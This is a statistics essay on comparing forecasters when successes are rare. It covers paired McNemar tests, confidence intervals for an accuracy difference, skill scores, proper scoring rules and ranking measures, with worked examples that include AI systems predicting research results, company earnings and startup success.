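A low base rate and a low number of successes usually occur together, so it's easy to blame one for a problem caused by the other. Minus, Coley and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Behavior of prediction performance metrics with rare events*, using a simulation based on the records of about three million mental health visits. The event to predict was self-harm, fatal or not, within 90 days. They drew samples of 5,000 to 1,000,000 visits and set the event rate at about 0.5%, 0.9% or 1.8%. For each combination of sample size and event rate, they trained three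 kinds of prediction model on 2,500 simulated samples, estimated each model's performance from its own sample, and compared the estimate with its performance on 1.6 million fresh visits.

One of the study's measures was AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen event a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen non-event. The error in the estimated AUC depended on the number of events, whatever the event rate. By about 1,800 events, the estimates were no longer systematically too high or too low. The error in estimated sensitivity also depended on the number of events, while the error in estimated specificity (one minus the false alarm rate) depended on the number of non-events.

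The errors in estimates of precision and accuracy, however, depended partly on the event rate itself. For a given sample size, estimates of precision were further off when events were rarer. Minus and colleagues call this unsurprising, because the event rate is part of the definition of both measures.

The sensitivities of A and B are so uncertain because there are only six successes, not because the base rate is 15%. They would be just as uncertain with 600 projects and a base rate of 1%, which would also give six successes.

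The figure of 1,800 events doesn't apply to a test of A and B. The researchers trained the simulation's models on the same samples they used to estimate performance, and each model had 149 variables to learn from. In the smallest samples, with about 23 events, logistic regression (a standard statistical model) had a true AUC of only 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. More events therefore helped partly by improving the training. A and B have already made their forecasts, so more successes would only improve the measurement of their skill. But even the smallest samples had nearly four times as many events as the 40 projects have successes.

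## When does a lead of a few correct calls mean anything?

Forecaster A made three more correct calls than forecaster B on 40 projects. They disagreed on nine of them, and A was right on six and B on three. If they were equally accurate, a gap of three or more in either direction would occur about half the time, so the lead is weak evidence that A is better.

### Why overlapping intervals are the wrong test

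The two forecasters' intervals overlap (74% to 95% for A and 65% to 90% for B), but this doesn't show that the difference between them is not significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution*, a guide for authors and reviewers, lists drawing that conclusion from overlapping intervals among common errors.

Requiring that the two intervals not overlap is too strict even when the forecasters judge different cases. Two intervals just touch when the gap between the estimates equals the sum of their arms (an arm is half an interval's width), and chance would rarely push both estimates that far in opposite directions. If the estimates are independent and have standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂, the standard error of their difference is √(*s*₁² + *s*₂²), which is smaller than *s*₁ + *s*₂. Cumming (2008), in *Inference by eye*, calculated that two 95% intervals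 for independent means have a p-value of about 0.01 when they just touch and 0.05 when they overlap by about half an arm.

When the forecasters judge the same cases, separate intervals also don't show how often they are wrong on the same ones. Suppose a third forecaster, C, made 29 correct calls, and A was right on those 29 projects and on six that C got wrong. C's interval, 57% to 84%, overlaps A's by about ten points, but the paired test described below gives a p-value of 0.03.

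Pairing helps because some cases are easy for everyone and others are hard for everyone. Bowyer and colleagues point out that these shared effects cancel when the comparison is made case by case. The benefit depends on the correlation between the two sets of right and wrong calls. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, reanalysed 40 comparisons from a public leaderboard of language models and found that the unpaired method needed a median of 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one. The correlation for A and B is only 0.19, so pairing reduces the number of cases needed by about a fifth.

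### The exact McNemar test

McNemar's test (1947) uses only the discordant cases, those that one forecaster gets right and the other gets wrong. A and B were both right on 29 projects and both wrong on two. These 31 projects add equally to both totals, so they don't affect the lead. On the other nine, A alone was right six times and B alone was right three times.

If A and B are equally accurate on future projects, A is right alone as often as B is. Each disagreement is then equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that nine tosses split at least as unevenly as six to three:

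1. There are 2⁹ = 512 equally likely sequences of winners.
2. A wins exactly six in 84 of them, seven in 36, eight in 9 and all nine in 1, which makes 130.
3. The chance that A wins six or more is therefore 130/512, or 0.25.
4. B could have led by the same margin, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, 0.51.

In general, if the leader wins *a* of *n* disagreements, then

*p* = 2 × [C(*n*, *a*) + C(*n*, *a* + 1) + … + C(*n*, *n*)] / 2ⁿ

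where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cases out of *n*. If the formula gives more than 1, as it does for a tie, the p-value is 1.

The same number of disagreements can give a very different p-value if they split differently. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) explains the test with a made-up comparison of two methods on 20 cases. The methods disagree on nine cases, as A and B do, but one method wins eight of them, which gives a p-value of 0.04.

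A small lead can appear even between two runs of the same language model. In *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026), the researchers gave Opus 5 the same 18 flawed items twice. It rejected nine the first time and eight the second, but its verdict changed on seven items. The first run was right on four of those seven and the second on three.

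### An interval for A's lead

A's accuracy is 7.5 percentage points higher in the sample. The evaluator needs an interval for that difference to see how large A's advantage might be, because the p-value does not show this.

The simplest confidence interval for the difference in accuracy comes from scoring each project +1 if only A was right, −1 if only B was right and 0 otherwise. A alone was right on 6 of the 40 projects and B alone on 3, so the mean score is 3/40 = 0.075. The variance is 9/40 − 0.075² = 0.219, so the standard error is √(0.219/40) = 0.074. The mean plus or minus 1.96 standard errors gives a 95% interval from −7 to +22 percentage points.

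This is the paired version of the textbook interval, and it has the same weakness in small samples. If two forecasters agree on every case, its width is zero. Newcombe (1998), in *Improved Confidence Intervals for the Difference Between Binomial Proportions*, calculated its coverage for 9,100 combinations of true values and sample sizes between 10 and 100. On average, the 95% interval contained the true difference 85% of the time. Coverage for an alternative built from Wilson intervals averaged 97% and never fell below 90%.

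The alternative can be calculated by hand. The Wilson interval for A's 87.5% extends 13.6 percentage points below that figure and 7.0 above it. The interval for B's 80% extends 14.8 points below and 9.5 above.

1. Estimate the correlation between A's and B's correct calls. Multiply the 29 projects that both got right by the two that both got wrong, then subtract the product of the two kinds of disagreement: 29 × 2 − 6 × 3 = 40. Newcombe also subtracts half the number of cases as a correction, which leaves 20. Dividing by √(35 × 5 × 32 × 8) = 212, the product of all the right and wrong totals under the root, gives 0.094.
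2. The lower end applies if A is worse than it looked and B is better, so it combines A's downward arm with B's upward arm: √(13.6² + 9.5² − 2 × 0.094 × 13.6 × 9.5) = 15.8.
3. The upper end combines the other two arms: √(7.0² + 14.8² − 2 × 0.094 × 7.0 × 14.8) = 15.7.
4. The interval runs from 7.5 − 15.8 to 7.5 + 15.7, or −8.3 to +23.2 points.

Tango's 1998 interval applies Wilson's idea directly to the difference. It includes every true difference that would make the observed lead unsurprising. The formula in Elazmeh, Japkowicz and Matwin (2006), *Confidence Interval for the Difference in Classification Error*, gives an interval of −8.2 to +23.5 points for A and B. So on 100 future projects, A could plausibly make anywhere from eight fewer to 23 more correct calls than B.

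### A lead of five is never enough

Under the exact two-sided test, a lead of five or fewer correct calls is never significant at the 5% level, no matter how many cases there are.

A lead of *d* calls is most convincing when the leading forecaster wins *d* disagreements and loses none. The p-value is then 2 × (1/2)ᵈ, which is 0.0625 for a lead of five and larger for any smaller lead. We still have to show that extra disagreements can't lower the p-value if the lead stays the same.

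If each forecaster wins one more disagreement, the lead is still *d*, but the imaginary coin-toss contest has two more tosses. These tosses change whether A's lead in that contest reaches *d* only if two wins raise it from *d* − 2 to *d* or two losses lower it from *d* to *d* − 2. Two wins and two losses each have a probability of one in four. Before the extra tosses, a lead of *d* − 2 is at least as likely as a lead of *d*, because it is no further from an even split. The extra tosses therefore make a lead of *d* or more at least as likely as before, so the p-value cannot fall. For a lead of five, the p-value is lowest when A wins all five disagreements, at 0.0625.

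A lead of six correct calls is significant only if the leader was right every time the two forecasters disagreed. The more of those disagreements the trailing forecaster got right, the larger the lead has to be.

| Disagreements won by the trailing forecaster | Wins the leader needs | Lead | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 0.039 |
| 2 | 10 | 8 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 12 | 9 | 0.035 |
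| 4 | 13 | 9 | 0.049 |
| 5 | 15 | 10 | 0.041 |

B won three, so A would have needed 12 wins instead of six. In large tests, the required lead is roughly twice the square root of the number of disagreements. In one of Kotawala's comparisons, two models answered 10,042 questions, and their scores differed by 0.46 percentage points, or about 46 questions. The exact p-value was 0.054, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

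The limit is especially severe for comparisons with always-no. A forecaster disagrees with always-no only on the projects it flags, gaining one correct call for each hit and losing one for each false alarm. A's three hits and two false alarms give a p-value of 1, and B's four and six give 0.75. A perfect forecaster's lead equals the number of successes, so if a test set contains five or fewer, even that forecaster cannot significantly beat always-no on accuracy. At the 1.9% success rate that Chen and colleagues give for startups, a random sample of about 260 would contain five successes on average.

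The 40 projects contain six successes, so a perfect forecaster would just pass, with a p-value of 0.031. A single mistake would make it fail, because one missed success makes the score five to zero (p = 0.0625) and one false alarm makes it six to one (p = 0.125).

Comparing a forecaster's accuracy with that of always answering no can understate the evidence of skill. Suppose five of 40 projects succeeded and a forecaster flagged exactly those five. Someone picking five projects at random would match that result once in 658,008 attempts on average, so it would be overwhelming evidence of skill. The accuracy comparison would still give a p-value of 0.0625.

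### The mid-p version and one-sided tests

The exact test is stricter than its nominal 5% level. With nine disagreements, an eight-to-one split has a p-value of 0.04 and a seven-to-two split has one of 0.18, and no p-value in between is possible. Two equally accurate forecasters would therefore produce a significant result only 4% of the time. With five or fewer disagreements, no split would be significant.

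The mid-p version counts the observed split at half weight, which means subtracting its probability from the two-sided p-value. For A and B, that gives 0.508 − 84/512 = 0.34. The result always equals the exact p-value for a score with one more win for the leader (here, seven to three). The smallest lead that can be significant therefore falls by one call. A score of five to zero becomes significant, at 0.031, but a lead of four never does.

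Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, calculated how often the exact and mid-p versions of the test find a difference when there is none. For 35 to 60 cases, the average rate was 2.1% for the exact test and 3.7% for the mid-p version. The mid-p version isn't guaranteed to stay below 5%, but it did in all 9,595 situations they tried. They advise against ever reporting the exact test.

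One example is a study of 21 children before and after a stem cell transplant. The number with over-reactive airways rose from two to eight, because seven children developed the problem and one lost it. The exact p-value for this difference is 0.070, and the mid-p value is 0.039.

The exact test remains common, and its guarantee on the false positive rate is useful to an evaluator who wants to avoid disputes about false positives. For most comparisons of a few dozen cases, the mid-p version seems the better default. The evaluator has to choose between them before seeing the results, because the two tests give different verdicts on a score of five to zero and an evaluator who chose afterward could pick the verdict they preferred.

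A one-sided test also lowers the limit by one call. It tests only whether A is better than B, so it doesn't double the probability, and a lead of five to zero gives a p-value of 0.031. This is valid if the evaluator chose the direction in advance and would treat a large lead for B the same as no difference. That might be true of an investor deciding whether to replace B with A, but not of someone who wants to know which is better. Even with a one-sided test, A's lead gives a p-value of 0.25, far from significant.

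### How probable is it that A is better?

An investor may care less about significance than about the probability that A is the more accurate forecaster, which a Bayesian calculation can provide. With a uniform prior for the share of disagreements that A would win in the long run, six wins and three losses give a beta distribution with parameters 7 and 4. The probability that this share is above one half, and therefore that A is more accurate, is 83%.

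The remaining 17% is half the mid-p value of 0.34. The same relationship holds for any split under the uniform prior, so the two methods use the same evidence but give different quantities. With a score of five to zero, the probability that the leader is better is 98%, although the lead is not significant under the exact test.

Bowyer and colleagues also describe a simpler calculation that ignores the pairing and uses a separate uniform prior for each forecaster's accuracy. For A and B, it gives about 81%. They prefer uniform priors so that the results depend on the test, not on the evaluator's expectations.

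But an investor often has relevant expectations. If A and B have similar training and use the same information, a large difference between them is unlikely. If the investor's prior is as strong as 18 earlier disagreements, with each forecaster right in nine, the probability that A is better is only 71%.

Whether 83% is enough depends on the decision. If A and B cost the same and the investor has to hire one of them, A is the better choice on accuracy, because the lack of statistical significance does not favor B. If A costs more, the size of its advantage matters too. Under the uniform prior, the investor can expect A to be right in about 64% of future disagreements. If A and B keep disagreeing on 9 of every 40 projects, the investor can expect about six more correct calls per 100 projects from A than from B, which may not be worth a much higher fee.

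A public claim that A outperforms B needs stronger evidence than a six-to-three result. If the uniform prior described the forecasters well, evaluators who announced a winner after every such result would be wrong about one time in six. The 83% also refers only to accuracy, so B's flags can still earn an investor more if successes pay well enough.

### An AI system against experts on 45 pairs

Wen and colleagues write that their system for predicting research results "beats human experts by a large margin". It led the experts' majority vote by seven correct calls (29 to 22), which could be statistically significant. But the p-value depends on how many pairs both sides got right, and the paper gives only the totals.

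| Pairs both got right | Only the system right | Only the experts right | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 (the most possible) | 7 | 0 | 0.016 |
| 21 | 8 | 1 | 0.039 |
| 20 | 9 | 2 | 0.065 |
| 14 (about what unrelated calls would give) | 15 | 8 | 0.21 |
| 6 (the fewest possible) | 23 | 16 | 0.34 |

The lead is significant only if the experts were right on at most one pair that the system got wrong. That seems unlikely unless the same pairs were easy for both. The researchers have the answers for each pair, so they could settle the question by publishing that count.

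They also compared the system with the best expert on each topic. Together, these experts got 27 pairs (60.0%) right. The system led them by only two calls, which cannot be significant. This comparison favors the experts, because the researchers chose them using their results on the same pairs.

A coin flip is the natural comparison for a different question, whether the system can predict research results at all, and the researchers have more data on that. They tested the system on 33 pairs built from unpublished ideas, which other researchers had spent an average of 103 hours each implementing. It got 21 right (63.6%), with a 95% Wilson interval of 47% to 78%. The result is encouraging, but luck could explain it, since a fair coin flipped 33 times would land at least that far from an even split about 16% of the time.

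On the full set of 1,585 pairs, the system got 77% right, with an interval from 75% to 79%. Pairs from the same paper may not be independent, which would make the interval wider, but 77% is too far above 50% for luck to be a plausible explanation. The researchers showed the system each pair in both orders and counted inconsistent answers as wrong, so a system that guessed at random each time it saw a pair would have scored about 25%. The same language model without the training scored about 51%.

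The full set is strong evidence that the system can predict which published ideas work better. It does not show that the system is better than experts, because the experts judged only 45 of the pairs. The system was less accurate on those 45 than on the full set, so the experts might also have done better on the rest.

### Forty wins out of fifty

A few dozen cases can be enough to tell two forecasters apart when the difference in their accuracy is large and every case can reveal it. *AI beats analysts in predicting quarterly earnings, study shows* (Roberts, 2026) describes a test that *Fortune* ran with Samaya, an AI startup that claimed to predict company results better than Wall Street analysts. *Fortune* and Samaya chose 50 large companies due to report between October 26 and November 5. Samaya supplied an estimate of revenue or earnings per share for each company at least a day before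 its report. Bloomberg's published consensus served as the analysts' estimate.

Samaya's estimate was closer than the analysts' to the actual result for 40 of the 50 companies. For Verizon, Samaya predicted revenue of $34.52 billion and the analysts predicted $34.77 billion. The actual figure was $34.31 billion. If each side had an even chance of being closer, a split of 40 to 10 or wider, in either direction, would occur about once in 42,000 tests. The 95% Wilson interval for Samaya's share of wins runs from 67% to 89%.

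The test has only ten more cases than the comparison of A and B, but it has 50 disagreements instead of nine. Each company counts as a disagreement unless the two estimates are equally close. In contrast, A and B both correctly predicted failure for 27 of the 40 projects, and those cases give no evidence about which of them is better.

Roberts notes that this was a small sample from a single earnings season. The 50 results may not be independent, since the same economic news can move many companies' earnings in the same direction. 50% may also be the wrong baseline for skill. If most companies beat the consensus that season, a rule that slightly raised every consensus figure could also have won most of the comparisons. Judging by the test, luck in 50 independent coin tosses is a very poor explanation for Samaya's lead, but a comparison over another season that included such a rule would show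 more about Samaya's skill.

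## What do other scores show that accuracy hides?

B made two fewer correct predictions than a forecaster that always predicts failure, yet the projects it flagged succeeded six times as often as the rest. Accuracy reflects only the first fact. Other scores also reflect the second, but some rank A higher and others rank B higher.

### Skill without beating always-no

Fisher's exact test checks whether the flagged projects did better than random picks would have. It holds the number of flags and the number of successes fixed, then calculates how often a random selection would contain at least as many hits. For A, this means comparing the five flagged projects with five picked at random.

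1. There are C(40, 5) = 658,008 ways to choose five projects from 40.
2. Exactly three successes turn up in C(6, 3) × C(34, 2) = 20 × 561 = 11,220 of these selections, four turn up in 510, and five in 6.
3. That makes 11,736 selections with three or more hits, so the p-value is 11,736/658,008, or 0.018.

The same calculation for B's four hits in ten flags gives 0.026. These p-values are one-sided, which suits an evaluator who only wants to know whether the flags are better than random. Doubling them gives 0.036 and 0.052.

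Against always-no, the p-values were 1 for A and 0.75 for B. The two sets of results are compatible because the standards are so different. A forecaster beats always-no on accuracy only if more than half of its flags succeed, but it beats random flags if more than 15% do. B's 40% lies between the two, so B shows detectable skill but is still less accurate than always-no.

Sources disagree on whether that counts as skill. Ebert and Milne (2021), in *Methodological and conceptual challenges in rare and severe event forecast-verification*, credit a forecaster with skill if it does better than chance. On that basis they defend Finley, whose tornado forecasts were less accurate than always saying no. *Assessing the skill of yes/no predictions* sets a stricter standard, under which a prediction has skill only if it is worth more than the best guess made without it, given the losses from each kind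 of error. B fails this test if misses and false alarms are equally bad, but it may pass if misses are sufficiently worse.

The evidence of skill is also fragile. With one fewer hit and one more false alarm, the p-value for either forecaster would be about 0.15.

### Four scores, two rankings

Several scores combine the four cells of the table in ways that stop the correct negatives from dominating.

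- **Peirce's score** is sensitivity minus the false alarm rate. It is 1 for a perfect forecaster and 0 for one whose flags are unrelated to the outcomes. Medical papers call it the Youden index.
- **Balanced accuracy** is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that the forecaster called correctly. It equals (1 + Peirce's score) / 2, so the two always rank forecasters the same way.
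- **F1** is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity, which works out as 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses). It ignores correct negatives.
- **The Matthews correlation** is the ordinary correlation between flags and outcomes, with each coded as 0 or 1. Its formula is (hits × correct negatives − false alarms × misses) / √(flagged × unflagged × successes × failures).

| | A | B | Always-no | Flag everything |
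|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 87.5% | 80% | 85% | 15% |
| Peirce's score | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Balanced accuracy | 72% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| F1 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.26 |
| Matthews correlation | 0.48 | 0.40 | undefined | undefined |

B is ahead on Peirce's score and balanced accuracy, and A is ahead on the other three.

Ebert and Milne's derivation of Peirce's score helps explain the disagreement. Flagging ten projects at random would average 27 correct calls, and B made 32, so they would credit five correct calls to B's skill. Flagging five at random would average 30.5, and A made 35, which is 4.5 more. A perfect forecaster would flag six projects and get all 40 right, 10.2 more than the 29.8 that six random flags would average. Peirce's score divides each forecaster's gain over random flagging by the perfect forecaster's gain, which gives 5/10.2 (0.49) for B and 4.5/10.2 (0.44)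 for A.

A later formula, the Heidke score, has the same numerator but divides it by the number of calls that the forecaster's own random equivalent would get wrong. B scores 5/13 = 0.38 and A scores 4.5/9.5 = 0.47, so changing only the denominator reverses the ranking.

In 1885 the mathematician M. H. Doolittle proposed a measure for Finley's forecasts that, as Murphy's formulas show, is the square of the Matthews correlation. It is the product of Peirce's score and a second difference, the success rate among flagged projects minus the success rate among the rest. B has a small lead on Peirce's score, but A has a large lead on the second difference, 0.51 to 0.33, so A has the higher product. A contemporary, Henry Farquhar, objected that Doolittle was multiplying a test of how many events the forecaster predicted by a test of how many predictions came true. Doolittle complained that Peirce's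 method "attaches very little importance to the proportion of predictions fulfilled".

Researchers disagree about which score to use. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, prefer the Matthews correlation to F1 and accuracy because it is high only if a forecaster does well in all four cells. Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman (2021), in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy*, also prefer it to balanced accuracy and Peirce's score. Ebert and Milne conclude instead that Peirce's score is the only adequate skill score in the literature for rare and severe events.

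They also object that F1 doesn't correct for chance. Flagging five of the 40 projects at random would give an F1 of about 0.14, flagging ten at random would give about 0.19, and flagging all of them gives 0.26. So without the rest of the table, a reader can't tell whether a forecaster with an F1 of 0.26 has any skill.

### The price of a miss

Each of these scores counts a miss as equivalent to some number of false alarms, and the ranking of A and B depends on that number. As with the investor's gains and losses, B is preferable if a miss counts as more than four false alarms, and A is preferable if it counts as fewer.

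In accuracy, one hit offsets one false alarm, but in Peirce's score it offsets as many false alarms as there are failures per success. With 6 successes and 34 failures among the 40 projects, each hit adds 1/6 to Peirce's score and each false alarm subtracts 1/34, so a hit offsets 34/6, or about 5.7, false alarms. B scores higher because it makes only four extra false alarms for each extra hit.

The relative weight of misses and false alarms also sets a decision cut-off, the probability of success above which a project is worth flagging. The cut-off equals *L* / (*G* + *L*), the precision at which the investor broke even, with *L* now the loss from a false alarm and *G* the loss from a miss. Equal losses give a cut-off of 50%, and a miss as bad as four false alarms gives 20%. For Peirce's score, the cut-off is the base rate. Kubo (2019), in *Why do some probabilistic forecasts lack reliability?*,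 proved that forecasts with reliable probabilities always get their best Peirce score at that cut-off.

The probability above which flagging a case raises F1 depends on the forecaster's current F1. The denominator of F1 is the number of flags plus the number of successes, so one more flag adds 1 to it and, on average, adds 2*p* to the numerator, where *p* is the case's probability of success. The extra flag raises F1 only if *p* is more than half the current F1. That cut-off is 27% for A and 25% for B. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (2021) gives the same rule for Gilbert's 1884 score, which ranks forecasters in the same order as F1. Oddly, to maximise either score, less skilful forecasters should issue warnings at lower probabilities than skilful ones, even though a miss is equally harmful for both.

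The best choice for the 40 projects at every price follows from the four cells.

| One miss costs | Decision cut-off | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 0.67 false alarms | Above 60% | Always-no |
| 0.67 to 4 false alarms | 20% to 60% | A |
| 4 to 14 false alarms | 6.7% to 20% | B |
| More than 14 false alarms | Below 6.7% | Flag everything |

An investor can use such a table without settling on an exact cut-off. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumor is malignant. The usual recommended cut-off is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. Clinicians from several countries gave cut-offs between 5% and 40%. The model did better than operating on everyone or on no one across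 that whole range, so the disagreement didn't affect the verdict. Over the same range, the verdict on A and B would depend on which cut-off the investor used.

Van Calster and colleagues argue that the cut-off should depend on the consequences of the decision, and advise against searching for the one that maximizes a statistical score. They say the Youden index rests on an assumption that is almost never true in medicine, that sensitivity and specificity matter equally. Searching for a cut-off on the test cases also inflates the score.

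Peirce's score can be just as unsuitable for startups. At a base rate of 1.9%, it gives a hit as much weight as about 52 false alarms. A forecaster that flagged half of the successes and 10% of the failures would score 0.40, nearly as much as A, but only 9% of the startups it flagged would succeed. An investor who backed them all would have to gain more than ten times the amount at risk on each success to make a profit.

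Even so, most researchers report accuracy, which counts a false alarm and a miss equally. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025) used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences, one on machine learning, one on its social effects and one on its use in health. Accuracy was the most common measure at the first two, used in more than half of the papers that evaluated yes-or-no classifiers.

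### A good forecaster that never flags anything

Suppose a new forecaster, D, gives each of the 40 projects a probability of success instead of a yes or no. It gives ten projects 40% and the other 30 projects 7%. Suppose also that D is calibrated, meaning that projects succeed as often as its probabilities imply.

To maximize expected accuracy, D should flag only projects with a forecast chance of success above 50%. No project has one, so D would flag nothing, like always-no, and its expected accuracy would be about 85%. With a cut-off of 20%, D would flag ten projects, as B did, and its expected accuracy would fall to about 80%. D knows the same amount about the projects in both cases, and neither accuracy figure measures that knowledge.

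The Brier score uses the probabilities directly. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with success coded as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. If a project's true chance of success is *p* and the forecaster says *q*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)²

The first term on the right comes from chance in the outcome, which no forecaster can remove. The second is the penalty for stating the wrong probability, and it is zero only when *q* equals *p*. D's expected score is therefore (10 × 0.4 × 0.6 + 30 × 0.07 × 0.93) / 40 = 0.109. A forecaster that gave every project a 15% chance would have an expected score of 0.129. D's score is about 16% better, even though the two forecasters would make identical yes-or-no calls at a 50% cut-off.

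A score with this property is called strictly proper. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) defines it as a score whose expected value is best only if the forecaster reports its actual probability estimate, so it encourages careful and honest forecasts.

The log score is also strictly proper. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. D's expected log score is 0.36 (with natural logarithms), compared with 0.43 for the constant 15%. The log score differs from the Brier score mainly in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. If a project succeeds after a forecaster gave it a 1% chance, the Brier penalty is 0.98 and the log penalty is 4.6. At 0.1%, the Brier penalty barely changes, but the log penalty rises to 6.9, and at 0% the log penalty is infinite.

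In *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025) use a benchmark called Prophet Arena to test how well language models forecast events that people bet on in prediction markets. They argue against accuracy with a smaller example. Suppose an event has a true chance of 60%, and Alice forecasts 60% while Bob forecasts 100%. Both predict that it will happen, so both have an expected accuracy of 60%, although Alice's forecast is perfect and Bob's is badly overconfident. Alice has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 to Bob's 0.40. Yang and colleagues add that anyone who manages risk needs to know how confident a forecast should be.

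In the paper's results for 1,367 events, the models ranked differently on different measures. Among five that it highlights, Claude Sonnet 4 came third on the Brier score and first on calibration, while Grok-4 came second on the Brier score and fourth on the return from betting on its forecasts. GPT-5 had the best Brier score, at 0.184, slightly ahead of the market's 0.187, but betting on its forecasts returned only 94 cents per dollar. The paper also warns that a raw Brier score means little without a baseline, because the same event can be very uncertain a week ahead and nearly certain on the day.

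Proper scores can also disagree with scores based on yes-or-no calls. There were 23% more malignant tumors than the tumor model predicted. When Van Calster and colleagues corrected its probabilities, every strictly proper score improved, but accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation at the 10% cut-off got worse, so an evaluator who looked only at those three would have rejected the better version.

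Flores and colleagues show that the Brier score is equivalent to averaging the loss from a forecaster's errors over every decision cut-off from 0% to 100%, with equal weight on each. The log score gives more weight to cut-offs near 0% and 100%. Critics in medicine had objected that no clinician would use most of those cut-offs, so Flores and colleagues offer a version that averages only over a plausible range, such as 5% to 20%.

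None of this helps with A and B, because they gave only flags. If the evaluator treats a flag as 100% and no flag as 0%, the Brier score is the share of wrong calls. An evaluator who wants more information than accuracy provides has to ask for probabilities, or at least a ranking, before the outcomes are known.

### Scoring a ranking

A ranking allows a comparison without a cut-off. A flagged five projects and B flagged ten, so they may differ partly because B is more willing to flag. Suppose that B ranks all 40 projects, its ten flags are the top ten, and the six successes are in places 2, 4, 7, 9, 20 and 31. B's top five then contain two successes, compared with three in A's five flags.

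AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen success ranks above a randomly chosen failure, summarizes the whole ranking. The 6 successes and 34 failures form 6 × 34 = 204 pairs, and B ranks the success higher in 152 of them, so its AUC is 0.75. Random rankings average 0.5, whatever the base rate. AUC is short for "area under the curve", and the curve plots sensitivity against the false alarm rate at every cut-off.

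The area under the precision-recall curve uses precision in place of the false alarm rate. (Recall is another name for sensitivity.) A common way to calculate it is to note the precision at each success in the ranking and take the average. At B's first success, one of the top two projects has succeeded, at its second, two of the top four have, and so on:

(1/2 + 2/4 + 3/7 + 4/9 + 5/20 + 6/31) / 6 = 0.39

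Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, point out that the chance level of the area under the precision-recall curve is the base rate, so it varies across test sets. In small samples the chance level is somewhat higher than the base rate, because a success ranked first by luck raises the area a lot. With six successes in 40 cases, the base rate is 0.15, but random rankings average 0.22.

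Many researchers prefer the precision-recall area when successes are rare, and Saito and Rehmsmeier argue that the ROC curve can mislead readers in such data. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, reject the claim that the precision-recall area is generally better when successes are rare. They searched more than 1.5 million papers for the claim's origin and found that authors often made it without a citation, or cited papers that had not argued it. They also proved that swapping two neighboring cases ranked in the wrong order raises AUC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking, but raises the precision-recall area more near the top.

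In B's ranking, swapping the first two projects, which puts a success at the top, raises AUC by 0.005 and the precision-recall area by 0.083. Swapping the projects in places 30 and 31 also raises AUC by 0.005, but it raises the precision-recall area by only 0.001. The choice of score should therefore depend on how the investor will use the ranking, not on how rare success is. The precision-recall area suits an investor who will back only the top few projects, while AUC is more suitable if nobody knows yet how far down the list the investor will go.

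The extra weight at the top makes the area sensitive to small changes in small tests. One swap between neighbors in the ranking moved B's area from 0.39 to 0.47. *Resolving power* (2023) notes that the precision-recall curve is estimated imprecisely when the sample is small and successes are rare, and questions whether its advantages justify that imprecision.

### Six successes under every score

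Other scores still depend on the same few successes. Combining the Wilson intervals for sensitivity and the false alarm rate gives a 95% interval for Peirce's score of 0.10 to 0.76 for A and 0.09 to 0.74 for B. Correctly predicting one more or one fewer success changes the score by 0.17, more than three times the gap between the two forecasters. B's lead comes entirely from the successes. The forecasters disagreed on only three of them, and B was right on two.

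AUC has the same problem. *Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) gives a simple approximation for its variance:

AUC × (1 − AUC) × (1/successes + 1/failures) / 4

For six successes and 34 failures, the two fractions are 1/6 (0.167) and 1/34 (0.029), so the successes account for 85% of the variance. The standard error of B's AUC is about 0.10, or 0.12 by a more accurate formula. B's true AUC could therefore be anywhere from barely above guessing to nearly perfect. Doubling the number of failures would reduce the standard error by only about 4%.

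Probabilities carry more information than flags, but chance can still put the worse forecaster ahead. Even if D's probabilities were exactly right, the constant forecast of 15% would get a better Brier score on about one set of 40 projects in six, mostly when two or fewer of D's ten favorites succeed. The evaluator also could not confirm D's calibration from one set, since four successes among the ten favorites would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 17% to 69%.

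### A ranking of 130 startups

Bae and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve as the main measure for DIALECTIC, their system of debating language models. They chose the number of arguments and rounds of debate that gave the largest area on 129 startups, then tested the system on the other 130, where its area was 0.242. About a quarter of those 130 had succeeded, so random rankings would average about 0.25, or 0.28 if the area is calculated as the average precision at each success.

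On this measure, the system did no better in the final test than a random ordering would on average. With only about 33 successes, that could be due to bad luck, so it doesn't prove that the ranking is worthless. But Bae and colleagues write that successful companies cluster at the top of the ranking, and an area of 0.242 is hard to reconcile with much clustering in the test set. The area was larger on the startups they used to choose the settings.

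The DIALECTIC paper's main claim is that its system matches the precision of human investors. The investors' precision is based on the funds' two successes in six investments, and its interval of 10% to 70% would include almost any plausible precision for the system. Six startups picked at random from the 259 would include at least two successes about 47% of the time. The investors' record therefore doesn't show skill, so matching it is weak evidence that the system has any.

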